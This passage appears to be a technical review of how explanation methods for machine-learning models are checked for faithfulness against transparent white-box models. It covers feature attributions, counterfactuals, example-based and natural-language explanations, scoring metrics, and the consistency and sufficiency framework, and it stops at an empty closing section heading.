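# Extending the White-Box Check to Counterfactual, Example-Based and Natural-Language Explanations

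## What the white-box check is and why automating it is an open question

The white-box check tests methods that explain the outputs of machine-learning models. The tester takes a model simple enough for people to follow its reasoning, applies the explanation method as though the model's workings were hidden, and compares the explanation with what the model actually did. Researchers have used the check since at least 2016, mostly on explanations that score input features by importance. For explanations that take the form of sentences, past cases or "what if" alternatives, it is still unclear whether a computer can make this comparison or a person has to check each explanation against the model.

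### Models, explainers and explanations

A deep neural network computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers. An engineer can inspect all of them and still not know why a particular applicant was denied a loan, so researchers often call such models black boxes. A white-box model lets a reader trace exactly how the input leads to the output. Examples include small decision trees, linear models, which add up weighted inputs, and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the answer from the most similar stored case. An explainer is the method that produces explanations. It is usually a separate program from the model, although a language model that explains its own answer is both model and explainer.

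A toy lending model makes the different kinds of explanation concrete. It approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least 40 and debt is at most 10 (both in thousands), and it ignores the applicant's postcode. Someone with an income of 35 and a debt of 6 applies, and the model refuses. There is no mystery about why: the income falls short, the debt is within the limit, and the postcode plays no part. An explainer with no access to the rule might describe the refusal in any of these ways:

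- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its importance to the output: "income 1, debt 0, postcode 0".
- A counterfactual explanation presents a changed input that would have received a different output: "with an income of 40 and the same debt, you would have got the loan".
- An example-based explanation points to other cases: "the bank also refused an applicant with an income of 34 and a debt of 7".
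- A natural-language explanation uses ordinary sentences: "your income is below the minimum for this loan".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the explainer instead writes that the applicant's debt was too high for such a modest income. This sounds right because loan officers do weigh debt against income, but it is false of the toy model, which never compares the two. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the now-standard account of the difference between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If a bank's model rejected applicants by postcode, the faithful explanation would name the postcode, and a reviewer might well dismiss it as absurd.

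*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) uses heat maps, which colour the regions of an image that supposedly drove a classification, to illustrate an ambiguity a reviewer would face. When a heat map highlights something odd, the model may have relied on the wrong part of the image, or the explainer may have misreported a sound model. The model and the explainer can each be right or wrong, which makes four combinations, and an observer who judges by the heat map's appearance draws the correct conclusion in only one of them. A white-box model removes the ambiguity because the tester already knows what the model did and can attribute any mismatch to the explainer.

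Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement should have no place in evaluating faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, they wrote, since "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Measuring whether users make better decisions with an explanation does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and do better at their task, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's decisions.

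Language models widened the gap because they are good at producing fluent justifications. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues argued that language models' explanations of their own answers are "plausible by default", and noted that the field had no agreed measure of their faithfulness. Little had changed by November 2026, when the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still treated faithfulness as an open validation problem. Nobody can observe an opaque model's decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

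### Why researchers want the check to run by itself

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three kinds of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts work on a real task. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people work on a simplified one. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses computation alone, so an automatic white-box check would belong in this category.

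The main practical argument for automation is volume. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, repeat the point that small changes to an explainer's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than user studies could test. Practitioners also need a dependable test. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% named not knowing how to check explanation quality as a difficulty, while 23.5% said they had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small and probably leans towards people who like explanation tools, so the true figures could be higher.

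Many tests are meant to measure faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model go through 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while 11% included a user study. But people doubt what the results mean. In interviews for *ExCritique* (2026), a tool for inspecting explanation scores in bulk, all nine participants said that automated judges and metrics were becoming popular. Several were unsure whether the scores tracked quality at all, and one said that "the most important issue is making sense of the score". A white-box model is attractive here because the score then measures something definite.

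### What the reviews say

Nauta and colleagues studied 361 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2014 and 2020 and sorted their evaluation methods under twelve properties of a good explanation. They place the white-box check under correctness, their word for faithfulness. In their definition, the tester trains a white-box model to make the predictions, applies the explanation method to it "as if it was a black box", and compares the explanation with the model's true reasoning. Since the tester can see all of that reasoning, they can also see how much the explanation leaves out. A description of the toy lender that mentioned only the income threshold would be correct but incomplete, because it would omit the debt limit.

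In their table of methods, Nauta and colleagues cite seven papers for the check and link it mainly with four types of explanation:

- feature importance;
- decision rules;
- white-box models, meaning simple models that stand in for complex ones;
- localization, which marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant without a score.

Text and prototypes do not appear. The reviewers count nearest neighbours and influential training examples as prototypes. They give counterfactuals no category of their own because they hold that a counterfactual answers a different kind of question but still takes one of the listed forms.

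The table records what the reviewers found in use, so its gaps do not prove that the check cannot work elsewhere. The pattern is probably due to convenience. A linear model's reasoning already consists of one number per feature, and a decision tree's consists of rules. The explanation and the model's actual reasoning are then in the same format, so a program can compare them with very little interpretation.

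The same review describes a related but more popular method, the controlled synthetic data check, used in eighteen papers. The tester controls the data, while the model stays opaque. For instance, Oramas and colleagues generated pictures of flowers in which only colour separated the classes, trained a network on them, and checked whether the explanations picked out the coloured part. This method does cover prototypes, but again not text. Unlike the white-box check, it assumes that the model learned the intended reasoning. Nauta and colleagues advise testers to support this assumption by reporting the model's accuracy.

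High accuracy is limited evidence that a network has learned the rule used to label its training data. A network trained on thousands of past applications labelled by the toy lending rule, in a city where postcode tracks income closely, could reach near-perfect accuracy by relying on postcode. Scoring explanations against the rule would then penalise an explainer that correctly named postcode and reward one that wrongly named income. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model's behaviour, and only the latter is relevant to faithfulness.

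Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also identify a limitation of the white-box check. Classifiers built from hand-written rules can test only explainers that work from inputs and outputs, because these classifiers lack the learned internals that other explainers inspect. Testers can partly address this by setting the parameters of a small neural network by hand, or by training a language model on a decision rule they choose, as *Pando* (2026) does. With the trained model, however, they are less certain of what it learned.

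The idea of extending the check to other explanations comes from Dembinsky and colleagues. Their review, which closed its database search in January 2025, drew on 362 publications and condensed the metrics in them into 41 groups. The white-box check is the last of these, metric V.41, with twelve references, compared with 119 for comparison with ground-truth datasets. In the table of metrics, feature attributions have a full tick for V.41. Example explanations and natural-language explanations have a tick in brackets, which means that the reviewers find the use plausible but have not seen it reported. DFKI, the German research centre behind the review, also publishes the entry for V.41 in an online catalogue. The reviewers write there that a white-box model makes it possible to verify whether an explanation is consistent with the known reasoning. They call this straightforward for a person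 reading the two side by side, but write that turning it into an automatic evaluation "remains challenging but potentially feasible".

They do not say where the difficulty lies, and their category of example explanations is broad. In section 4.1.3 of the review, Dembinsky and colleagues define it as explanations that consist of instances in the model's input space, and they include counterfactuals, prototypes and influential training examples. The remark in V.41 therefore covers counterfactuals too. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input, but running the model again will not settle whether a past case influenced an output, because that claim concerns how the model arrived at the output.

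Natural-language explanations have the least support. Only two of the 41 metrics have a documented use on them, and one of those measures whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. An explainer could do well on that metric while being consistently wrong.

The reviewers add that, for every kind of explanation, the white-box check is limited because it belongs to a class of metrics that evaluate an explainer under special conditions rather than where people will use it. An explainer that misdescribes a two-threshold rule has a real defect, but passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because an explainer that describes the rule perfectly may still go wrong on a large neural network.

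### What an automatic version needs

A person can check the explanation "your income is below the minimum" against the lending rule at a glance. To do the same, a program needs three separate parts: a model whose reasoning is known, a way to turn the explanation into a checkable claim, and a rule for scoring that claim.

The model must use the kind of reasoning that the explanation describes. The toy lender doesn't use past cases, so "the bank also refused an applicant with an income of 34" could be true without describing anything the model did. Testing such an explanation requires a model that uses past cases to decide. The tester also needs good grounds for calling the model transparent. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. They cite attention mechanisms, components of neural networks that some researchers took for built-in explanations until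 others questioned their faithfulness.

Turning the explanation into a claim takes almost no effort for an attribution, which is a list of numbers, or for a counterfactual, which is an input to feed back into the model. It is harder for sentences. "Your income was a little low" gives a feature and a direction but no threshold. "Your finances did not meet our criteria" is consistent with the rule but gives almost no information about it. If the program misreads a sentence, the check counts that mistake against the explainer. Dembinsky and colleagues avoid this problem for text generated by filling a template from, say, an attribution. They do not regard such text as a genuine natural-language explanation and recommend evaluating the underlying attribution instead. Free text from a language model has no such underlying explanation to evaluate.

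An explanation can be hard to score even when its claim is clear. "Your income was below 45" has the right feature but the wrong threshold. An income of 40 and an income of 60 would both have secured the loan, and whether the second counterfactual should score lower depends on whether the explainer was meant to give any change that works or the smallest one. Text-similarity measures do not help much. For natural-language explanations, DFKI lists BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap in wording with a reference text and would therefore treat "your income was below 40" and "your income was not below 40" as nearly the same, although they contradict each other.

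*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that this problem extends well beyond text. It considers three established criteria for attributions and for rationales (selections of the input features that matter) and proves that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It traces such disagreements to three choices the tester makes: how to read the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results into a score. A tester with a white-box model knows how the model reasons but still has to make these choices.

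Lenders in the United States who refuse an applicant must state the principal reasons. In their case study, Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposal for choosing those reasons, which ranks notices of a fixed length. The applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 6 was refused because of income alone. A notice that had to list two reasons would include one that did not count against the applicant in the model, and the scoring rule would have to set a penalty for including it.

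## How the check is scored for feature attributions

A program can already run the entire white-box check for feature attributions. For example, suppose a linear model computes a score as 3*a* − 2*b* + 0*c*, and the tester wants to check an explanation of its output at *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 5, where the score is −1.

### From the model to a score

The tester first fits a white-box model to data or writes one. Besides linear models and decision trees, DFKI lists additive models, whose output is a sum of separate terms. A fitted model has realistic weights, while a written one lets the tester decide which difficulties the explainer will face.

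Next, the tester derives a reference explanation from the model's parameters. For the linear score, the tester can, for example, multiply each weight by the feature's value, which gives the contributions (3, −4, 0) that add up to the score. The tester then runs the explainer, which can submit inputs and read the outputs but cannot see the formula. Finally, a program compares the explanation with the reference for each of many inputs and averages the results.

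If the explainer returns (4, −1, 2), the usual scores come out as follows:

- Precision is the share of the explainer's chosen features that the model really used, and recall is the share of the used features that the explainer chose. The explainer's top two features are *a* and *c*, but the model used *a* and *b*, so both scores are 1/2.
- Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the features by size. It equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of features and *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Here the reference order is *b*, *a*, *c* and the explainer's is *a*, *c*, *b*, which gives −0.5.
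- Cosine similarity treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them, so doubling every number in the explanation makes no difference. Here it is 0.70.
- Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the two lists. It is 0 for a perfect match and 4.67 here.

These scores can disagree badly. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, give the example of a reference (0.32, 0.2, 0.42) and an explanation (0.21, 0.3, 0.12). The explanation ranks the three features in reverse order, so its rank correlation is −1, yet its cosine similarity is above 0.8. They prefer rank correlation because users often see only a short list of the most important features. However, they compute it on absolute values, so an explainer could get every sign wrong and still score 1.

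### Recovering the features that a model used

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, contains the best-known early use of the check. LIME explains a single output by running the model on many altered copies of the input and fitting a linear model to the outputs. To test it, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews, using 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs. They restricted both kinds of model to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered to each prediction. Each explainer could choose up to ten words and was scored on recall.

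LIME recovered more than 90% of the words on both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. It did much worse on the trees than on the regressions, because removing a single word from a tree's input often has no effect. Likewise, if an applicant to the toy lender fails on both income and debt, correcting only one does not change the refusal.

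Recall is a lenient score in this set-up. If a model used only four words of a review, an explainer could add six irrelevant ones without lowering its recall. Recall also doesn't measure whether a word counted for or against the prediction, or by how much. The result is therefore good evidence that LIME found the words these models used, but it doesn't show whether the weights were right.

When Guidotti (2020) wrote *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, the usual test measured whether an explainer could reproduce the model's decisions, which an explainer can do while giving the wrong reasons. To check the content of explanations more closely, Guidotti generated many transparent classifiers, each with a built-in reference explanation. In the image version, which Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) describe in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation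 of XAI*, the classifier detects a particular pattern in a picture made of small cells, and that pattern is the reference explanation.

Scoring is less straightforward for tables of numbers, where Guidotti used the gradient as the reference, meaning how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) object in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* that a gradient and a contribution can have opposite signs. In the linear score above, the gradient for *b* is always −2, but at *b* = −1 the feature adds 2 to the score. An explainer that correctly reported this contribution would get a lower score when compared with the gradient.

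### Measuring each feature's contribution

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues looked for models whose feature contributions they could read off directly. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability *p*. Its log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal a constant plus the sum of each weight times its feature's value, so they split into one part per feature, which the probability itself does not. They found a similar sum for naive Bayes, a classifier that measures how typical each feature's value is of each class. In that sum, each feature contributes the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probability densities at its value.

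They compared LIME with two other explainers on 20 datasets. SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between an output and the average output. Local permutation importance (LPI) replaces a feature's value with values from other cases and records the average change in the output. On logistic regression, the average rank correlations with the reference were 0.50 for LIME, 0.40 for SHAP and 0.55 for LPI, though some correlations on individual datasets were negative. LPI also scored highest on naive Bayes, but LIME scored highest on both models when the researchers used cosine or Euclidean similarity instead of rank correlation.

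Changing how the data was prepared had an even larger effect. By default, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues standardised each feature, subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so that zero means an average value. When they instead used min-max scaling, which sets the lowest value to zero and the highest to one, LIME's score on logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15 and LPI's from 0.55 to 0.17, while SHAP's stayed at 0.40. Under a third method, robust scaling, SHAP scored highest, at 0.62. The models' accuracy and most of the explainers' scores on naive Bayes hardly changed. They suspected that explainers rely on hidden assumptions about how features are distributed, but did not explain why only one kind of model was affected.

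The choice of reference may be part of the answer. They defended their reference as the only decomposition that the model uses to produce its log odds. But even the simple score 3*a* − 2*b* + 0*c* has several reasonable references at the point (1, 2, 5). The coefficients, (3, −2, 0), show how sensitive the score is to each feature, and they put *a* first. The contributions, (3, −4, 0), show how much each feature adds compared with a value of zero, and they put *b* first. If the features have averages of 0, 1.5 and 5, the contributions compared with an average case are (3, −1, 0), which puts *a* first again.

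An explainer that returns the coefficients would get these scores:

| Reference | Values for *a*, *b*, *c* | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 3, −2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contributions measured from zero | 3, −4, 0 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| Contributions measured from the averages | 3, −1, 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

Precision and recall are perfect in every row, since all three references agree that the model uses *a* and *b* and ignores *c*.

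Rescaling the data has the same effect as moving from one row to another. A weight times a value measures a feature's contribution from zero, and min-max scaling puts zero at the feature's lowest value instead of its average. On a linear score, LPI always measures from the average, whatever the scale. Switching to min-max scaling therefore changed the reference but not what LPI measured, so LPI's score would have dropped even if its explanations were as good as before. In naive Bayes, rescaling a feature changes both classes' densities by the same factor, which cancels out, so the reference stays the same. LPI scored 0.63 there under all three methods. The change of reference cannot fully explain the results, because SHAP also measures from an average and its scores followed a different pattern.

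### Putting explanations and references on the same footing

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, criticise earlier studies for scoring LIME and SHAP against the raw coefficients of a linear model. LIME returns coefficients for standardised data, so Carmichael and Scheirer convert these to the original units and then multiply by the feature values. SHAP returns contributions measured from an average, so they add the average back. After these conversions, every explainer's output estimates the same quantity, and a perfect explanation should equal the reference.

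Their models can also contain interactions between features. For example, at *x* = 1, *y* = 3 and *z* = 4, the three terms of the score 2*x* + *xy* + *z* contribute 2, 3 and 4. The second term belongs jointly to *x* and *y*, and the formula does not determine how to divide it, but most explainers give one number per feature. Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm, MatchEffects, therefore links each term of the model to every part of the explanation that shares a feature with it, and compares totals within each linked group. Here the terms 2*x* and *xy* are grouped with the explainer's numbers for *x* and *y*, and the term *z* is grouped with its number for *z*. If the explainer returns 3.5 for *x*, 1.5 for *y* and 4 for *z*, the totals match in both groups (5 and 4), and the explanation is scored as perfect.

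Because features can be grouped, an explainer could credit the entire output of 9 to "*x*, *y* and *z* together" and match the total without explaining anything. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a second score for how closely the groups of features correspond. For each link, they divide the number of shared features by the number that appear on either side, then average within each group and across groups. The feature-by-feature explanation gets 0.83, and the one that credits all three together gets 0.44. Neither score detects a bad split inside a group. An explainer that gave 0 to *x* and 5 to *y* would score as well as the feature-by-feature explanation, even though *x* alone accounts for 2.

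The researchers ran five explainers on 2,000 randomly generated formulas, 16 of which they had to discard. Errors grew with the number of features and interactions in the formulas. SHAP was the most accurate and explained 91% of the models, against 39% for LIME. LIME's average results improved with more features only because they excluded the harder formulas, on which it failed. The random formulas may also have suited SHAP, which assumes that features are independent, because the researchers drew each feature's values independently.

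SHAP also did best on real data, where it didn't have that advantage. Carmichael and Scheirer trained additive models and neural networks on data about house prices, reoffending, credit and handwritten digits, and SHAP had the lowest error in all seven combinations of dataset and model. For an additive model of Boston house prices, its average cosine distance from the reference (one minus the cosine similarity) was 0.001, compared with 0.709 for LIME.

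Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues had found LIME ahead of SHAP on average with standardised data. The two studies used different models and datasets, and also processed the explainers' outputs differently before scoring them. A tester needs to check what the reference measured before relying on either ranking.

### One rule, two ways of computing it

Decision trees raise a different problem, because two trees can agree on every possible applicant but apply different tests to the same one. One tree for the toy lending rule might test income first and refuse the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 6 without testing debt. Another might test debt first, which this applicant passes, and then test income and refuse.

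Testers often use the features along a tree's decision path as the reference. An explanation that names only income then has a recall of 1 for the first tree and 1/2 for the second. An explainer that can only query the trees gets the same outputs from both, so it cannot distinguish them, and no single explanation can match both paths.

Explainers that inspect a model's internals have the opposite problem, because they can give different explanations of models that behave identically. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven explainers on 14 hand-built neural networks, each of which detects a particular arrangement of atoms in a molecule. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. The test measured how reliably each explainer ranked the atoms in the arrangement above the others. One explainer, Integrated Gradients, adds up the output's sensitivity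 to each input along a path from a blank input to the real one. It ranked the atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 networks, but for only one after the researchers changed the formula for the networks' final step in a way that left every classification the same.

Matuszek and colleagues also built a second version of one network, adding redundant calculations on neighbouring atoms. It made the same predictions as the original, but Integrated Gradients now assigned some of the importance to the neighbours. The researchers count this as an error because those atoms don't affect the output, though someone who wanted to know which atoms the network had processed might disagree. They warn against using their benchmark to rank explainers, because hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is in trained networks.

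A tester can remove the ambiguity between the two trees by deriving the reference from the model's outputs instead of its internal steps. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *XAI-Units*, a library of small tests modelled on software unit tests. Each test pairs a dataset with a hand-built network that has one specific behaviour, such as a feature that cancels another. For most tests, the library calculates the reference by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero, and scores explainers by mean squared error. The choice of baseline still matters, but anyone can see it in the code.

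Every explainer had an error of 0.005 or less on a plain weighted sum. On the cancellation test, a sampling version of SHAP had an error of 0.055, three gradient-based explainers had 0.175, and KernelSHAP, the version that fits a linear model, had 0.470. The library also exposed a fault in a popular software package, whose DeepLIFT explainer assigned importance to features that could not affect the output, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that the package applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

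### Why a program can do the comparison

A program could find that fault because the explanation and the reference shared a format. Where the formats differ, a simple conversion is usually enough. One of the explainers in *WOMBAT* scores the bonds between atoms instead of the atoms, so Matuszek and colleagues gave each atom the sum of its bonds' scores. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces an attribution method and a benchmark with known answers, proposes feeding scores from such checks into automated machine-learning systems to select or tune an explainer without human help. The tester still has to choose a reference and a baseline, but only once, and the same few lines of code can then score any number of explanations.

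## Theory: treating every explanation as a claim about the model's behaviour

Rules, past cases and changed inputs share no format that would let a program compare them directly. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) make them comparable by asking what each explanation implies about the model's behaviour on other inputs. If a bank refuses someone because "your income is below 40", it should also refuse everyone else with an income below 40. A tester can check this using only the model's outputs, without a reference explanation.

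### Consistency and sufficiency

In the framework, the model *f* turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*). The explainer *e* turns the same input into an explanation *e*(*x*), which is some property of the input. For a photograph that the model labels "savannah", the explanation might be "contains a zebra". Dasgupta and colleagues want explanations to have two qualities:

- Consistency means that inputs given the same explanation get the same output. If the explainer returns "contains a zebra" for two photographs, the model should label both "savannah".
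- Sufficiency means that inputs to which the explanation applies get the same output. The model should label every photograph of a zebra "savannah", even one for which the explainer returns "contains a baobab tree".

Sufficiency requires a relation *A*(*x*, π), which is true when the explanation π applies to the input *x*. Whether it holds depends on the input alone and not on the model's output. To measure either quality at *x*, the tester draws another input *x*′ at random from the data that the model meets in use:

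consistency at *x* = Pr[ *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*) ]

sufficiency at *x* = Pr[ *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *A*(*x*′, *e*(*x*)) is true ]

The explainer's overall score is the average over all inputs. (Nauta and colleagues use "consistency" for something else, namely whether identical inputs get identical explanations.)

Suppose the toy lender receives 100 applications. Thirty applicants have incomes below 40. Another ten have incomes between 40 and 45, and the lender approves eight of them and refuses two for their debts. An explainer tells only the 30 lowest earners that their "income is below 45". The lender refused all 30, so the explanation's consistency is 1 even though its threshold is wrong. The error lowers its sufficiency to 0.8, because the statement is true of 40 applicants and the lender refused only 32 of them.

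Consistency is a weak requirement on its own. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sentiment classifier whose input texts all contain a comma and a full stop. An explainer that highlights the comma in positive texts and the full stop in negative ones is perfectly consistent but explains nothing. It fails on sufficiency because the negative texts also contain commas.

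Dasgupta and colleagues also describe consistency as a guessing game. A guesser who sees only the explanation picks each possible output as often as it occurs with that explanation. If the lender refused 80% of the applicants who received a particular explanation, the guesser is right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. With two possible outputs, even a worthless explainer has a true consistency of at least 50%.

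### How each explanation becomes a region of inputs

A rule defines the region of inputs it applies to. For example, "income below 40" covers every applicant in that range, whatever their debt or postcode. Dasgupta and colleagues put three types of explanation in this group: the path through a decision tree, highlighted words in a text, and anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions, such as "income below 38 and debt under 8", within which the model nearly always gives the same output. Its sufficiency is the share of inputs in the region that get that output.

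An explanation that highlights words applies to every text containing those words, so even highlighting the whole input may not be sufficient. For example, a review that reads "great" is positive, but one that reads "not great" is negative. No selection of words from the first review is sufficient, because the second contains them all. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that a perfectly sufficient explainer exists exactly when no input is contained in another input with a different output. In SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, 21% of the texts violate this condition, partly because the dataset includes fragments of its own sentences. Testers who score explanations of text should therefore work out the best achievable score before attributing a low score to the explainer. Tables with fixed columns, like the toy lender's, do not have this problem.

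Explaining a decision with a prototype, such as a similar past case, implies that the model makes the same decision for every input in the area around that prototype. Dasgupta and colleagues offer two ways to define the area. It can contain the inputs that are closer to this prototype than to any other, but checking the claim then requires the full set of prototypes. It can also contain every input within a fixed distance of the prototype. Take the explanation "the bank also refused an applicant with an income of 34 and a debt of 7". With a distance of 5, the toy lender refuses everyone in the area. With a distance of 10, the area includes someone with an income of 42 and the same debt, whom the lender approves. The explanation doesn't specify the distance, so the tester's choice affects the score.

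Calling *x*′ the closest counterfactual to *x* implies that every input at a distance less than *d*(*x*, *x*′) from *x* has the output *f*(*x*). For example, if changing the income to 40 is the smallest change that would have secured the loan, then the lender refuses every applicant who differs less than that from the original one. The tester can score the region within this distance like any other rule.

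Most counterfactual explainers search for a nearby change without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the original output alone does not rule out. A closest counterfactual is always informative because it determines the outputs for a whole region. Any other counterfactual determines the output only at a single point, which implies nothing about neighbouring points if the model could be arbitrarily complex.

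Attributions fit the framework least well. LIME's linear model is meant to hold near the input, but LIME does not always specify how near, so the tester cannot tell which other inputs the explanation applies to. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assess attributions only for consistency. *DISCRET* (2024), which introduces a method for explaining treatment-effect estimates, likewise reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

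LIME can fail even on consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues ran it on a model that outputs 1 when two numbers have the same sign. The inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different outputs, but LIME gave both the same explanation, with an importance of 0 for the first number and 0.44 for the second. SHAP cannot fail in this way because its importance values always add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same explanation must have the same output.

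This consistency shows less than it seems to. For the linear score 3*a* − 2*b* + 0*c*, an explainer could assign the entire output to *c*, which the model ignores, and still be as consistent as SHAP. Comparing attributions with a reference remains the better test.

### Estimating the scores from a sample

A tester who cannot see inside the model can estimate both measures from a sample of *n* inputs. For each input *i*, let *N*ᵢ be the number of sampled inputs that share its explanation (for consistency) or to which its explanation applies (for sufficiency), counting the input itself. Let *S*ᵢ be the number of these that also have the same output. The estimate is

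*M* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*S*ᵢ − 1)/(*N*ᵢ − 1)

where an input scores 0 if its explanation covers nothing else in the sample. This rule pulls the estimate down. Suppose a sample contains five applicants, three of whom the lender refused with the explanation "income below 40", while the other two have explanations that cover nobody else. The estimate is 3/5, even if all five explanations are perfect.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove a limit on the error. Let *p*(π) be the share of all inputs that receive the explanation π, and *q*(π) the share that it covers. Then the expected squared error is at most

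4/*n* + ( Σ *p*(π) *e*^(−(*n*−1)*q*(π)) )²

where the sum runs over all explanations and *e* is here the base of natural logarithms. The term 4/*n* is ordinary sampling noise. The squared sum is the bias from explanations that cover too few inputs to appear twice in the sample. It follows that with *K* different explanations, a sample of *K* · (12/ε) · log(3/ε) inputs keeps the expected squared error below ε. For 64 explanations and a typical error of 0.1, this comes to about 440,000 inputs.

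The guarantee is very conservative. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the estimator on decision trees that served as both model and explainer, so the true score was 1. A small sample gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 leaves, and therefore 64 possible explanations, but with 2,048 leaves it took 4,300 inputs for the estimate to reach 0.9.

If every input has its own explanation, no finite random sample is large enough to estimate consistency. The proof uses a model that gives one output for half of an infinite set of inputs and a second output for the rest, and compares two explainers of that model. The first explainer gives every input a different explanation, so inputs with different outputs never share one, and its consistency is 1. The second pairs each input with one that has the opposite output and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5, the worst possible.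 A finite random sample will almost certainly not contain both members of any pair, so the tester sees only explanations that never repeat and cannot tell which explainer produced them. The same holds for sufficiency if an explanation applies only to the inputs that receive it.

An experiment on movie reviews shows the effect in practice. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to separate positive from negative reviews and estimated the scores of four explainers on samples of 1,000 reviews:

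| Explainer | What it highlights | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchors | Words chosen by querying the model | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First Word | The first word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All Words | The entire review | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The order of the first three rows makes sense, since Top Coefficient reads its answer directly from the model, Anchors must infer its answer from outputs, and First Word does not use the model. All Words has a true score of 1 on both measures, but the estimator gave it 0 because no two reviews were the same. First Word's consistency of 0.37 cannot be its true value either, since the minimum for two outputs is 0.5. The estimates are more useful for ranking explainers than as absolute scores, and even a ranking is misleading if one explainer repeats explanations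 much more often than another.

Coarsening explanations makes them repeat more often. Dasgupta and colleagues computed SHAP values for large ensembles of decision trees trained on six datasets. On census income data, the true consistency of the original values was 1, but the estimate was only 0.02. Cutting the values to two decimal places raised the estimate to 0.11, and cutting them to one raised it to 0.95. On a chess dataset, cutting to one decimal place still gave an estimate of 0, while keeping only the sign of each value gave 0.33. No method of coarsening was best on all six datasets.

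Free text needs the same treatment. A program that compares wording would count "Your income is below the minimum", "you earn too little" and "we require a higher income" as three different explanations, and a language model may rarely write the same sentence twice. A perfectly faithful explainer could then score close to 0, as All Words did. The program must first reduce the sentences to a smaller set of meanings, such as "income too low", "debt too high" and "both". Dasgupta and colleagues write this step as a function ψ from explanations to a smaller set, and treat two explanations as the same if ψ gives the same result for both. Extracting meaning from sentences is a problem in itself, but the theory already shows that the set of meanings must be neither too fine nor too coarse.

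If the program reduces explanations too coarsely, a bad explainer can score well. Suppose a lender refuses 90% of applicants and the program reduces every explanation to "finances". The consistency is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, although the explanations carry no information. Something similar may have happened when Dasgupta and colleagues rounded LIME's values to one decimal place on data from a bank's marketing campaign. This left hardly any distinct explanations, and the estimated consistency was 0.87.

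### What a white-box model changes

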